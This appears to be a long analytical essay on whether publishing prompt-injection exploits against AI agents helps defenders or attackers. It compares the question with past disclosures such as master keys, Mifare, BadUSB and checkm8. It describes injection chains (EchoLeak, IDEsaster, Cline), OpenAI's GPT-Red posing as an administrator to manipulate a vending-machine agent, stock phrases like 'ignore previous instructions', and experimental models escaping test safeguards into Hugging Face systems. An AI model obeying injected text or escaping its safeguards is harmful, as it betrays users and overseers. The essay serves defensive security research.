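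Requiring a person's approval is weaker. Few of the developers in Anthropic's study refused a plainly dangerous command, and a control may not appear when it should. Stuckey described a "Watch Mode" that makes Atlas pause on sensitive sites whenever the user switches away. Willison, whom Bargury quotes, tried it on GitHub and a banking site, and the agent kept working in both cases. Bargury wants hard limits of this kind but expects that applying them to whole websites would tire users until they stopped paying attention.

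A deployer can also switch off a feature, or avoid using it with sensitive accounts. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI advises Atlas users to run the agent logged out when it does not need their accounts, and to give it narrow tasks instead of telling it to deal with all their email. Bargury asks whether people will choose the logged-out mode when the logged-in one is readily available. Users can learn about the safer mode through publication, but it will still be less convenient.

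Only the vendor can retrain the model or change how the product displays images and links. The vendor also decides which actions skip approval. In May 2026 Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. Its agent could email the user's own inbox without asking, and outside images in those emails could leak private download links when the user opened the message. Snowflake's coding agent ran certain commands without approval because the company had listed them as safe, but an attacker could hide a harmful command inside one of them. Snowflake has since fixed this. Customers who learned of such a flaw before the fix could stop using the feature or keep it away from untrusted material, but they could not correct the vendor's rule.

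Publication may still help those customers indirectly, by putting pressure on the vendor. Zenity says that vendors often relax hard technical limits because competitors offer fewer restrictions. Public demonstrations give vendors a reason to keep those limits, at least if customers pay attention to them. Sometimes a public report is the only warning that users get. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* reviews a series of exploits by Johann Rehberger, who records in each post how the vendor responded to his private report. Vendors fixed some of the flaws but in "an alarming number of cases" did not. Once a vendor has declined to act, further secrecy protects users only to the extent that it keeps attackers from learning about the flaw.

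### Do deployers respond?

The evidence that deployers act on published exploits is thin. VentureBeat surveyed 100 technical decision-makers at companies ranging from startups to firms with more than 10,000 employees. Of these, 34.7% said their organisation had bought and deployed products made specifically to filter prompts and detect abuse, while 65.3% said it had not or could not confirm it. Most of the organisations without such products had no clear plan to buy them. VentureBeat published the results more than three years after Goodside's posts, in the same week that OpenAI said prompt injection might never be fully solved.

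The survey is a weak measure of whether publication works. VentureBeat does not explain how it chose the respondents. A share of 34.7% is impossible with exactly 100 people, so perhaps a couple of them skipped the question (34 out of 98 would give that figure). Even for a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way. The bigger problem is that the question is about buying filters, whereas the best response to a report like Guan's may be to take away a key or a command, which a company can do without buying anything. A company could have done this everywhere and still have answered no, while one that bought a filter could have left its agents with far too much access.

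Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reports that the research firm Gartner told companies to block AI browsers until they could manage the risks, including indirect prompt injection. Many companies take advice from Gartner, so its warnings could bring published research to people who never read security blogs. The article does not report how many companies blocked the browsers.

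Banks provide better evidence of action. After experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing safeguards in 2026 and got into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, several large and mid-sized US banks set up teams to study how they did it. Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* cites unnamed sources who say the banks then restricted their own agents' credentials and access to critical systems. Those measures would also limit the damage from a prompt injection. But the banks were reacting to a real break-in rather than a researcher's demonstration, and the models had not been following text injected by an outsider. Banks also have more security staff than most deployers.

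Deployers may react to incidents more readily than to demonstrations. Rehberger offers a plausible explanation based on "normalization of deviance", a phrase he borrows from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, and Willison endorses it. People have used Vaughan's idea to explain the Challenger space shuttle disaster. An organisation takes a risk, nothing goes wrong, and it gradually starts treating the risk as normal. Companies that have given agents too much freedom may likewise take the absence of an attack as proof that they are secure. A published exploit is meant to interrupt this process before anyone suffers real damage, but readers who have never seen such damage may dismiss the exploit as a stunt.

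How many deployers would have to respond depends on how much attackers already use the chain. Suppose they carry out $b$ successful attacks a day with it before publication and would carry out $u$ more afterwards. If a fraction $a$ of exposed deployers then close off the attack, publication reduces the daily total when

$$(1-a)(b+u) < b, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad a > \frac{u}{b+u}.$$

If publication would double the number of attacks, more than half of the exposed deployers must act for successful attacks to fall. If nobody is using the chain yet, $b$ is zero and successful attacks will increase unless every exposed deployer acts. This calculation assumes that attackers choose their targets without regard to who has acted, and that deployers who act stop the attack entirely. It also leaves out one large benefit. A company that takes secret keys away from its agent is safer against chains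 that researchers have not found or have not published, and it might accept that inconvenience only after seeing one chain work.

### What a pattern across products can teach

A report on a flaw in one coding assistant can mislead readers into thinking that the problem is limited to that product, and a company that uses it may switch to a competitor. Findings that the security researcher Ari Marzouk published in December 2025 suggest that switching is a poor response. The Hacker News (2025) reports that he spent six months testing AI-powered integrated development environments (IDEs), the programs in which developers write and run code, and found more than 30 vulnerabilities in products including Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot and Cline. He named the vulnerabilities IDEsaster.

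The attacks combined prompt injection with legitimate features of the programs, and could steal data or run an attacker's code on the developer's machine. Marzouk was most surprised that several attack chains affected every AI IDE he tested. He did not test every product on the market, and the total of 30 depends partly on how one counts the same chain in different programs. Still, a chain that worked everywhere he tried it suggests a shared design assumption rather than 30 separate mistakes. A feature that is harmless when a developer uses it can become dangerous when an agent that reads strangers' text can use it too.

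This gives deployers different options from an ordinary bug report. Changing supplier will probably not help much, but isolating the agent from passwords and valuable systems should help whichever IDE a team uses. Vendors whose products Marzouk never examined can also use the finding to check their own features for the same problem. Guan later called his GitHub attack the first public demonstration of one injection pattern across three major AI agents. That claim looks doubtful because IDEsaster came several months earlier, but the two findings support each other.

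Twenty-four of the IDEsaster vulnerabilities have CVE identifiers, so even a universal pattern can break down into individual flaws that vendors and customers can track. IDEsaster is therefore not a reason for finders to skip private reporting. But private reports alone would have hidden the pattern, since each vendor would have learned only about its own product and might have taken the flaw for an isolated mistake. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could privately warn a group of vendors about the pattern their products share. To reach every company whose developers use those products, it would have to tell the public.

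## Do published exploits help attackers?

Attackers can learn which permission to target from the same report that deployers use to decide which one to remove. In her November 2025 essay "AI Red Teaming Has An OPSEC Problem", AI security writer Disesdi Cox criticised AI red teams, the testers whom companies hire to attack their own systems, and argued that publishing successful prompts makes everyone less safe. (OPSEC, or operational security, is the practice of denying useful information to an opponent.) Miessler (2025) replied the same day in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*. This section relies on the passages he quotes for Cox's argument, and because he quotes them to rebut them, they may not show her case at its strongest.

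### Cox's argument and Miessler's reply

Cox's premise is that nobody can patch these attacks. A vendor that hardens a model against one prompt, or even 50,000, leaves a nearly infinite number of variations that still work. An attacker can keep altering a prompt that once worked until a variation succeeds, so the prompt stays useful even after the vendor blocks it. She concludes that a red team with a public library of test prompts endangers every client it has ever had.

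Gray Swan lists several public collections of attack prompts, one of which has more than 10,000 stars on GitHub.

Bargury and Cox both assume that working prompts never run out. Bargury concludes that there is little point in hiding one, and he wants researchers to share injections as freely as malware. Cox reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing in effect that one prompt leads to many others. She is right about the size of the harm only if working prompts are hard to find from scratch but easy to find from an example. If they are easy to find either way, publishing one gives attackers little extra help.

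Miessler thinks they are already easy to find. Anyone who wants to attack well-defended systems at scale, he writes, has long known how to build a program that combines and varies attack strings, and he says that he and many others can now get an AI model to build one from a single request. He also rejects the step from "unpatchable" to "not worth explaining". Defenders who understand an attack can put controls in place, and a control that removes 50–90% of the risk is worth having. (He offers that range as an illustration and cites no measurement for it.)

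Miessler compares Cox's position to old objections to Metasploit, a public toolkit of working exploits that both security testers and criminals use. He thinks anyone who wants to keep prompts secret must explain why they differ from other attack techniques that people share. Cox's explanation, which Miessler restates fairly, is that a prompt without a patch is more like a zero-day, a flaw that attackers can use before the vendor has a fix, and most security people agree that nobody should publish zero-days immediately. A Metasploit module, by contrast, usually targets a flaw that users can patch.

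Miessler's evidence that sharing helps defenders more than attackers is weak. He had his own AI system research the question with more than 64 agents arguing the two sides, and he reports mixed results that favoured sharing. This exercise surveyed arguments but did not count attacks. His claim about attackers is also partly a forecast. He writes that "we are extremely close" to any attacker being able to generate dangerous attack tools on request, which implies that some could not yet do so in November 2025. A published prompt would help those less skilled attackers most.

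Miessler and Cox disagree less about practice than the tone of their exchange suggests. Miessler says the testers he knows may describe a technique or announce a new class of attack, but they carefully keep any prompt that worked against a client out of what they release. He disputes Cox's claim that red teams routinely release such prompts. So both would withhold a payload known to work against a particular organisation, and their dispute is over general collections of prompts.

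Cox has since published an attack method herself. Cox (2026), in *AI Red Teaming Has A Subspace Solution*, describes a systematic way to find attacks on an AI system by studying similar models, and says plainly that attackers could use it. She gives two reasons. She had spent more than a year warning the heads of AI security companies, who ignored her, and states with enough computing power have most likely used the method already. The second reason is close to Miessler's argument against her. Her position is still consistent if a general method teaches defenders more than a single prompt does, but a general method could also help attackers more, because it works against many targets. (Part of its scientific basis is a 2017 paper on adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a model, and results about those may not carry over to agents that read email.)

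### How long an attacker's advantage lasts

Suppose publication at first causes $u$ extra successful attacks a day. That uplift ends when the vendor changes the model or product enough that the exploit and its close variants fail. It also ends when attackers would have found the exploit without help. If these events arrive at random, at average rates of $\lambda$ and $\rho$ per day, the expected total uplift is

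$$U = \frac{u}{\lambda + \rho}.$$

If each event would take 100 days on average, publication causes 50 days' worth of extra attacks. If the vendor never manages a useful change, it causes 100 days' worth. Cox is in effect claiming that $\lambda$ is close to zero, and Miessler that $\rho$ is large. Both could be right, and then the total would be small even though the weakness is permanent. The formula is crude, since one gang's rediscovery does not give the exploit to every other gang, but it shows what to look for in the evidence. Automated attack tools should raise $\rho$, and better training should raise $\lambda$.

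### What GPT-Red did

In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find prompt injections. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. In each round of training, the system picks a task, such as searching the web or editing code, and marks one place where hostile text could plausibly appear. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the target model and uses the result to revise the attack before submitting a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that alter anything a real outsider could not reach. GPT-Red is rewarded if the target misbehaves, and the target is rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. Both models learn from the results, so GPT-Red has to keep finding new attacks.

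OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from an earlier public competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. Wallace and colleagues caution that this does not mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not.

In another test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the flaws and says it is testing new safeguards.

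None of this shows what an ordinary attacker can do. OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, then its best model, and used about as much computing power on it as on the reinforcement learning of its recent commercial models. It keeps GPT-Red internal. During training, GPT-Red could query its target repeatedly and often had access to the probabilities that the target assigned to each token, and sometimes to the target's full sequence of actions. Someone attacking a stranger's email assistant would usually have much less information.

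The baseline model, GPT-5.5 with no special training as an attacker, is more informative about what outsiders can do. It did about as well as the human red-teamers when it had to write its attack without testing it, and considerably better when it could query the target. On ten data-theft tasks against OpenAI's coding agent Codex, it did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy tasks but stalled on the hard ones. These results support Miessler's claim that off-the-shelf models can already automate some of the work, though OpenAI's own researchers ran the test, and the commercial version might refuse to help a criminal.

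People also don't always use the tools they have. In a study described by 0x4d31, automated attempts succeeded about 69% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, yet only 5.2% of the red teamers automated anything. Those who did may have been more skilled to begin with, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of automation. But if most testers don't use the more successful method, many criminals probably don't either.

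### Does a published prompt give attackers a head start?

Two of the findings about GPT-Red favour Cox's view. In an experiment with a fixed attacker model, revising one attack based on earlier responses, the iterative process she describes, worked better than making the same number of independent attempts. Wallace and colleagues also found, from reading the outputs, that GPT-Red was easy to steer with a few examples or general guidance about strategy. A published exploit can supply both, so automation could make publication more useful to attackers by letting someone with little skill turn one example into many. Wallace and colleagues did not measure how much examples raised the success rate, which would be needed to settle whether it does.

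A published exploit also helps attackers more if it works on other models. Attacks that an early version of GPT-Red had tailored to one of nine models often failed to transfer well to the other eight. A prompt published for one product may therefore need substantial rework before it works against another. Attacks collected during training succeeded more often on older models, up to nearly twice as often, so a published exploit probably stays dangerous longest for deployers who keep using an old model.

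There is also some evidence that different groups find the same exploits independently. GPT-Red found an unusual type of attack in which the hostile text imitates the target model's own reasoning, so the model treats it as a conclusion it has already reached. Another research group discovered the same type at about the same time. If either group had kept it secret, the other would still have had it. One case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, and both groups were specialists, but prompt injection itself was also discovered independently more than once in 2022.

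The same attack type is evidence against a very low $\lambda$. OpenAI says it worked at least 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Countless variants remain after hardening, as Cox claims, but they may not all work as well as before. In a stricter test, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back whole datasets and all of agentic coding from training. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these unfamiliar attacks.

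So training against known attacks partly protects against unknown ones, but an attacker who can choose among many variants can still find many that work. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user supplies the hostile text. That result is weaker evidence of how the model would handle new attackers, because it trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

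### Injections on live web pages

If attackers were often copying published exploits, some of the copies should turn up on the web. In April 2026 Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, an archive that captures 2–3 billion pages a month. Google searched for common injection phrases, used its Gemini model to flag matches that seemed out of place, and then had people check the results. Many of the raw matches were harmless articles and research papers about prompt injection, so attackers do have plenty of material to copy.

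Most of the genuine injections were pranks, requests to AI summarisers, attempts to keep AI agents away, or attempts by businesses to get assistants to recommend them. A small number were attempts to steal data or delete files, mostly crude ones. Google saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025, and inferred that attackers were not yet using that research at scale.

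This is the most direct evidence against a large uplift, but it is limited. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and cannot contain private email or company documents, which is where an exploit like EchoLeak operates. The search also began with familiar phrases, so it might have missed a web page containing a copy of EchoLeak's email, which never mentioned an AI. Finally, Google's count of attempts on pages doesn't measure how many agents obeyed them.

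Google also found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It published no base number and calls the data-theft cases few, so the increase could be a small number of pages. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more for attackers who hijack them and attackers are automating their work.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives a more alarming account. It says attackers are using indirect injection in real attacks, and documents 22 techniques for building and hiding payloads. Its main example is a page selling "military glasses" through a scam advertisement. The page contained 24 injection attempts, each telling AI systems that review advertisements to approve it. Other pages tried to promote a fake betting site,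 trigger a purchase or destroy a database.

The advertisement is good evidence that at least one fraudster thought injection was worth serious effort, but it doesn't show that the attack worked. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a working ad-review system. It grades severity by what the attacker wanted, because defenders can rarely see which injections succeed. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against these attacks.

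Unit 42's findings offer some support for Cox. Most of the prompts it found relied on simple social engineering, such as claims of special authority or the "do anything now" persona, which jailbreakers had circulated publicly for years. Attackers evidently do borrow published wording. But these tricks are old and famous, so their reuse is weak evidence of how much a new, technically demanding exploit chain would help attackers. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint, another security firm, also found live payloads by searching for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", but a search like that will mostly find attackers who copy well-known wording.

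Attackers also probe AI systems without using injection. In January 2026 GreyNoise, which runs decoy servers to observe attackers, described a campaign that sent harmless questions to dozens of AI model endpoints. The senders seemed to be looking for badly configured servers that would give them free access to commercial models. Such activity shows that attackers are interested in AI systems, but it should not count as evidence that published prompts help them.

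### The Cline case

The closest thing to a real test of what happens after someone publishes an injection chain took place at Cline, which makes an open-source coding assistant. Cline used an AI agent to sort the problem reports people posted on its GitHub page.

- **21 December 2025.** Cline introduced the agent, which read report titles written by strangers and could run commands. An attacker could use it to tamper with files that Cline's release process would later reuse, and so reach the credentials for publishing Cline's software.
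- **1 January 2026.** Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the chain to Cline privately. He tried several more times over the following weeks and got no useful response.
- **9 February.** Khan published his findings. Cline removed the vulnerable process the same day and set about replacing its credentials, but left a working publishing token in place.
- **17 February.** Someone used that token to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, without asking for it. Developers downloaded this version about 4,000 times.

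The article of 9 February may not have caused the theft, even though the order of events suggests it did. Khan had earlier tested the chain on his own copy of Cline's project, and by his account somebody else found that test and used it against Cline. A working example was therefore exposed before he meant to publish anything. If the thief took the token before 9 February, the article did not cause the theft, though it may have affected when the thief used the token. If the thief took it in the short interval between the article and the repair, publication contributed directly.

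In either case, the attack depended on Cline's incomplete repair. If Cline had revoked the right token on 9 February, the thief could not have used it on the 17th. Publication also led Cline to close the entry point, which it had left open for 39 days despite a private report. Without publication, the agent might have stayed in place longer, and a working test was already available to anyone who came across it.

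The case shows that an attacker will use a researcher's working material against a live target, which Google's search of the web could not establish. It gives less support to the idea that the danger comes from the weakness being unfixable. Cline could have both removed the agent and replaced the credentials, and the harm followed because it did not replace the credentials properly.

### Attacks after the disclosure of ordinary flaws

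Conventional software has a much longer record. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras used data from Symantec's security software on 11 million computers to look for malicious files that analysts had linked to particular flaws and that were present before those flaws became public. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

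This large increase favours secrecy, but the 18 flaws were not a random sample, since attackers had already found every one of them useful. Attacks before disclosure were often aimed at a few victims, so even moderate use afterwards would be a large multiple. Disclosure also tends to bring a patch, press coverage and new detection tools together, and the study can't separate their effects from the effect of publishing details. Secrecy had also not protected the early victims, because attackers had been using the flaws long before disclosure.

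In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang tried to separate the effect of publishing a flaw from the effect of patching it. They used records of attacks on honeypots (decoy computers) to compare flaws that were secret, published without a patch, or published with one. On average, flaws published with a patch attracted the most attacks. Attacks jumped and then gradually declined when a patch revealed a secret flaw, but a patch for an already public flaw reduced attacks.

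A likely explanation is that a patch shows attackers where to look. They can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then attack people who have not installed the update. There are other possible explanations. Vendors may patch the most attractive flaws first, and decoys mainly record broad, automated attacks rather than those aimed at a chosen victim. The data also date from the early 2000s, when attackers had different tools and motives.

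React2Shell shows how quickly attacks can now follow disclosure. On 3 December 2025, the developers of React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, announced and patched the flaw, which let outsiders run code on some servers. Amazon reported that groups linked to the Chinese state were trying to exploit it within hours. Many attackers used public exploit code that did not work, and one group spent nearly an hour adjusting its attempts against a decoy. This matches Cox's expectation that attackers will use a faulty example as a starting point. However, the announcement, the patch and the first exploit code came out so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed to the attacks.

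These cases could overstate the danger of publishing a prompt injection. An exploit for a server flaw tends to work on every unpatched copy, and an attacker can scan the internet for those copies. An injection may fail on another model or on a second attempt, and the attacker often has to wait for somebody's agent to read it. Vendors also fix hosted AI products on their own servers, so attackers get no patch to study.

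They could also understate it. A patch gives attackers a reason to hurry, because the number of vulnerable machines shrinks as people update. If the weakness remains, attackers can wait until agents are more common or have access to more valuable data, and then use an exploit that seemed unprofitable at publication. Google's failure to find the 2025 prompts in use by February 2026 is therefore better evidence about the first few months after publication than about later years.

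## What happened when other unfixable flaws were published?

Some flaws in locks, cards, cars and phones have been on record for much longer than any AI exploit. Manufacturers could not patch these flaws, or could repair the devices only slowly, so attackers had years to use what they learned.

### Master keys

In a master-keyed building, each ordinary key opens one door and the master key opens them all. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Labs, worked out in 2002 how anyone with one ordinary key and access to its lock could make the master key. Blaze reports in *Cryptology and Physical Security* (2002) that the method succeeded at every institution where he tried it, on locks from five manufacturers. It usually took a few minutes with a metal file and some cheap blank keys, and it left no evidence.

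Blaze spent the autumn of 2002 quietly telling locksmiths, police and security specialists about a flaw in master-keyed locks. In January 2003 AT&T warned the public, because the details were already circulating and it judged that a warning would now do more good than harm. Schwartz (2003), in the New York Times story *Master Key Copying Revealed*, reports that a draft of Blaze's paper had leaked onto the internet. The method may not have been secret even in the autumn, because a public archive of cryptography papers records receiving the paper in October 2002. The paper gave the full method. A separate fact sheet for building managers, *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (Blaze, 2003), only outlined the attack, and explained who was exposed and what they could do.

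Locksmiths objected furiously. *Keep it secret, stupid!* (Blaze, 2003) reports that most of those who wrote to Blaze said both that everyone already knew the method and that it was too dangerous to publish. Both claims can be true, since a method can be familiar to locksmiths but new to most people who would misuse it, though Blaze treats them as contradictory. Schwartz's reporting suggests that this was the case here. An instructor at the lock maker Schlage said he taught the technique to locksmiths, and Marc Weber Tobias, who advised police on locks, replied that security managers had never heard of it. Tobias then gave instructions and materials to a 15-year-old, who made a working master key.

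Blaze's stronger complaint is that the industry had known for over fifty years and never warned its customers, who kept buying weak systems while better designs died out. Ignorance may only partly explain why customers bought them. The Schlage instructor told Schwartz that his company recommended harder-to-copy keys, which added 1 to 2% to the cost of each door, but that builders often chose the cheaper option.

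Nobody seems to have counted the burglaries that followed, which would be hard to do because the method leaves no trace. The lack of reported harm is therefore weak evidence that publication was safe. Repair was slow because someone had to visit every door. Owners could protect themselves by giving up master keys, or by splitting a building into separate systems so that one copied key opened less of it. FacilitiesNet's *Key Control Gains New Urgency* carried the warning to building managers, but it is unknown how many acted on it.

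The locks resemble AI agents in several ways. Specialists knew about the weakness long before customers did, it came with a convenience that customers wanted, and the best defence was to limit what one successful attack could open. But a burglar needs a key and has to be at the door, whereas someone attacking an email assistant can write to thousands of strangers from home.

### Two chips in two courts

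In 2008, the Dutch public transport card, London's Oyster card and passes to many buildings used a contactless chip called the Mifare Classic. Its maker, NXP, had designed its own cipher and kept the design secret. Researchers reconstructed the cipher and then found ways to recover the secret keys that protect a card. An attacker with those keys can copy or alter the card.

According to Radboud University Nijmegen (2008), its researchers demonstrated the flaws in March 2008 and immediately told the Dutch government and NXP in confidence. They sent NXP the paper in June, and NXP went to court in July to stop publication. The researchers held back the details until a conference in October. Computable, a Dutch trade publication, reports that the university offered to let an arbitrator settle the publication date and that NXP refused.

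NXP objected to the timing of publication. DutchNews.nl's *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008) quotes a director who wanted to prevent large-scale cloning and said the company had not been able to take extra security measures. In EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip*, NXP says that some customers would need months to change their systems and others would need years. A few more months of secrecy would therefore have helped only the customers who could change their systems fastest.

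The court in Arnhem refused the injunction. It held that a ban would violate freedom of expression, that the researchers had taken due care, and that the public needed to know about the flaws in order to act. Silicon Semiconductor quotes the court's finding that any damage to NXP came from making and selling a chip with shortcomings. That settles who is to blame but not whether publication would increase fraud, and someone who discovers a flaw has to consider both.

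London began issuing Oyster cards with a stronger chip within about two years, and the Dutch system changed its cards later. Replacement was slow elsewhere. *Ciphertext-only Cryptanalysis on Hardened Mifare Classic Cards* (Meijer and Verdult, 2015) reports that the Classic was still the most widely deployed contactless smartcard in the world, seven years after the ruling. Some people altered cards to travel free, but nobody seems to have reported cloning on the scale NXP feared. Unlike building owners, transport companies could compare a card's balance with their own records and block cards that did not match. An AI vendor that hosts its product can likewise watch for attacks and block them.

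An English court reached the opposite result in 2013. Megamos Crypto is a chip in car keys that communicates with the immobiliser, which stops the engine from starting without the right key. *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (Verdult, Garcia and Ege, 2015) describes three ways to recover the chip's secret key. One exploits the cipher itself, and only a complete redesign of the cipher would prevent it. The other two rely on carmakers having set up the chips carelessly, and one of these took 30 minutes on real cars.

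The researchers told the chip's manufacturer in November 2012, nine months before they planned to present the work. Volkswagen heard only in May 2013, according to The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen Sued Researchers To Hide Key Hacking Flaw* (2015). Volkswagen asked them to leave out the algorithm and sued when they refused. According to York University's summary of the decision, *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al*, Justice Birss thought that the claimants would probably prove at trial that the algorithm was confidential. He recognised the value of academic free speech but weighed it against "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars".

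The injunction was less protective than that phrase suggests, because the researchers had got the algorithm by taking apart the software of a key-programming device that anyone could buy. Local police had also told them of unexplained car thefts and strongly suspected that thieves were using electronic "diagnostic" devices to bypass immobilisers. But Verdult and colleagues write that the first attack on a secret cipher often follows within weeks of its workings becoming public. That supports the judge's fear, at least for thieves who did not already own such a device.

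At the 2013 conference, Verdult and colleagues gave a talk that left out the technical core. They published the paper in August 2015, after agreeing with Volkswagen to remove one sentence describing part of the chip's calculations. By then, to their knowledge, measures were in place against the two attacks that relied on poor configuration. Cars already on the road still had the weak cipher. If a car lasts about fifteen years, only about an eighth of them would have gone out of use during the two-year delay.

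The delay also had a cost for owners. The paper explains that an owner with a suitable radio reader could change a setting on the key to block the 30-minute attack. Few drivers have such a reader, but a garage or locksmith could have offered the service in 2013. (The injunction covered only key sections of the paper, so the researchers may have been free to give this advice separately.)

There is no public record of how many thefts the 2015 paper caused. Thieves had other options, since The Independent's *Car hacking scandal* reports similar weaknesses in the three other main immobiliser systems. As with prompt injection, an embargo gave time to fix poor settings and left the underlying flaw untouched. But Volkswagen could not change the cipher in a car it had sold, while OpenAI could send a retrained agent to every Atlas user at once.

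### Code that others could copy

A USB stick contains a controller chip with its own software. In 2014 Karsten Nohl and Jakob Lell found that an attacker could rewrite this software on many devices. A stick altered this way can identify itself to a computer as a keyboard and then type commands. Antivirus programs miss the change because they scan the files on the stick and cannot inspect the controller's software. Nohl and Lell called the attack BadUSB and demonstrated it in August, but kept their code private because they saw no quick fix.

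Withholding the code delayed a public release by less than two months. In late September, Adam Caudill and Brandon Wilson published code for an attack they had independently developed against one manufacturer's controller. They argued that defenders needed the code and that manufacturers would ignore the problem unless it was public. Nohl doubted that this would put pressure on anyone, because the weakness was in the USB standard, which no single company could change.

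The best-documented later crimes did not obviously depend on the published code. In January 2022 the FBI warned that a criminal group known as FIN7 was mailing malicious USB devices to American companies. The devices imitated keyboards, and security testers had been able to buy similar ones since about 2010. The published code worked on only one family of controllers, so an attacker whose USB stick had a different controller had to redo much of the work.

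BadUSB is technically the most similar of these cases to prompt injection. A computer accepts a device's claim to be a keyboard, much as a model may accept a stranger's text as an instruction, and both designs are useful because they accept so much. Code written for one USB controller may also fail on another, just as attacks tailored to one model often failed on others in OpenAI's tests. But an attacker must get each USB device into somebody's hands, and manufacturers had no practical way to update the sticks they had sold. Companies could protect themselves, at some inconvenience, by blocking unknown USB devices.

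The researcher who found checkm8, known as axi0mX, held back much less. In September 2019 axi0mX released working code that exploits the first program an iPhone runs when it starts. Apple writes that program permanently into the chip at the factory, so it could not repair any phone it had sold with the flaw. The exploit worked on models from the iPhone 4S of 2011 to the iPhone X of 2017. A familiar side effect of patching is that it can point researchers to similar flaws, and axi0mX had noticed Apple fixing a related mistake in software that it could update.

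axi0mX published for the benefit of security researchers and of people who wanted to remove Apple's restrictions from their own phones. Apple did not go to court. Both groups soon had a convenient tool based on checkm8, and companies that extract data from phones for the police adopted it too. Whether police use counts as harm depends on the police force and on whose phone it is.

The damage was limited because an attacker had to connect the phone to a computer by cable, and the effect disappeared when the phone restarted. Much of the data on a locked phone stayed encrypted because the exploit did not reveal the owner's passcode, and owners could improve their protection by choosing a longer one. Apple's newer chips lacked the flaw, and customers gradually replaced the affected phones. By 2023, no affected iPhone could run Apple's newest operating system.

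The equivalent of checkm8 for AI agents would be an exploit that works on several generations of models and that no update can fix. An exploit of an open-weight model comes closest, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Even then, whoever runs the model can restrict its tools. Prompt injection also differs from checkm8 in that it doesn't require a USB connection to the target.

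### The Kia and Hyundai thefts

The worst documented harm came from a method that no researcher had disclosed. Many Kias and Hyundais sold in the United States before late 2021 had a turn-key ignition and no immobiliser. Verdult and colleagues note that European and Canadian rules required immobilisers and American law did not, although 86% of new cars sold in the US had one. According to the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurance research body, only 26% of 2015 Kia and Hyundai models had an immobiliser as standard, compared with 96% for other makes.

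By early 2021, thieves in Milwaukee were using a method to start these cars that required no expertise or unusual tools. The city recorded more than 10,000 car thefts that year, about two thirds of them Kias and Hyundais. Videos then spread the method across the country, mainly on TikTok in the summer of 2022, and teenagers could learn it in under a minute.

The institute counted 1.6 theft claims per 1,000 insured Kias and Hyundais in the first half of 2020 and 11.2 in the first half of 2023, a sevenfold rise. Claims for other makes barely changed, so a general increase in car theft cannot explain the rise. By February 2023 the US road safety regulator knew of at least 14 crashes and eight deaths linked to the thefts.

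The videos' share of the blame for the rise is harder to estimate. Thefts in Milwaukee were already high before the national craze, and the videos were partly a result of the thefts. Thieves could also have taught each other in person, but probably not in so many cities so fast. The companies blamed social media, while several cities sued the companies for leaving out a standard part. The cities divided the blame roughly as the Dutch court had over Mifare.

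The fix came late and only partly worked. In February 2023 Hyundai and Kia began offering free software that keeps the engine from starting after the owner locks the car with the remote. The regulator said about 8.3 million cars were eligible, and each owner had to bring the car to a dealer or an event. Some older models could not take the update, so the companies offered steering-wheel locks. The institute later found that the software reduced thefts by more than half.

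At most, the instructions caused the whole increase, which was 9.6 of the 11.2 claims per 1,000. In that case, by the earlier formula for deployers' responses, about 86% of owners would have had to make theft impossible to return claims to the 2020 level. An update that halved thefts would have left 5.6 claims per 1,000 even if every owner had installed it, more than three times the 2020 rate.

### What separated the cases

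| Case | What an attacker needed | How easily the method spread | Repair of devices in use | What owners could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master-keyed locks | One key, its lock, little skill | Easily, on paper | Door by door | Drop or divide master systems |
| Mifare Classic | Radio contact with a card or reader, expertise at first | Easily once someone wrote software | New cards, over years | Operators could check their records |
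| BadUSB | A device in the victim's computer | Code for one controller family | Practically none | Block unknown devices |
| Megamos | Contact with key or car, considerable expertise | Slowly, unless someone sold a tool | New chips in new cars | Change a setting on some keys |
| checkm8 | The phone and a cable | Easily, as code | New phones | Longer passcode, or a newer phone |
| Kia and Hyundai | A parked car, almost no skill | In a short video | Car by car, from 2023 | Steering lock, then software |
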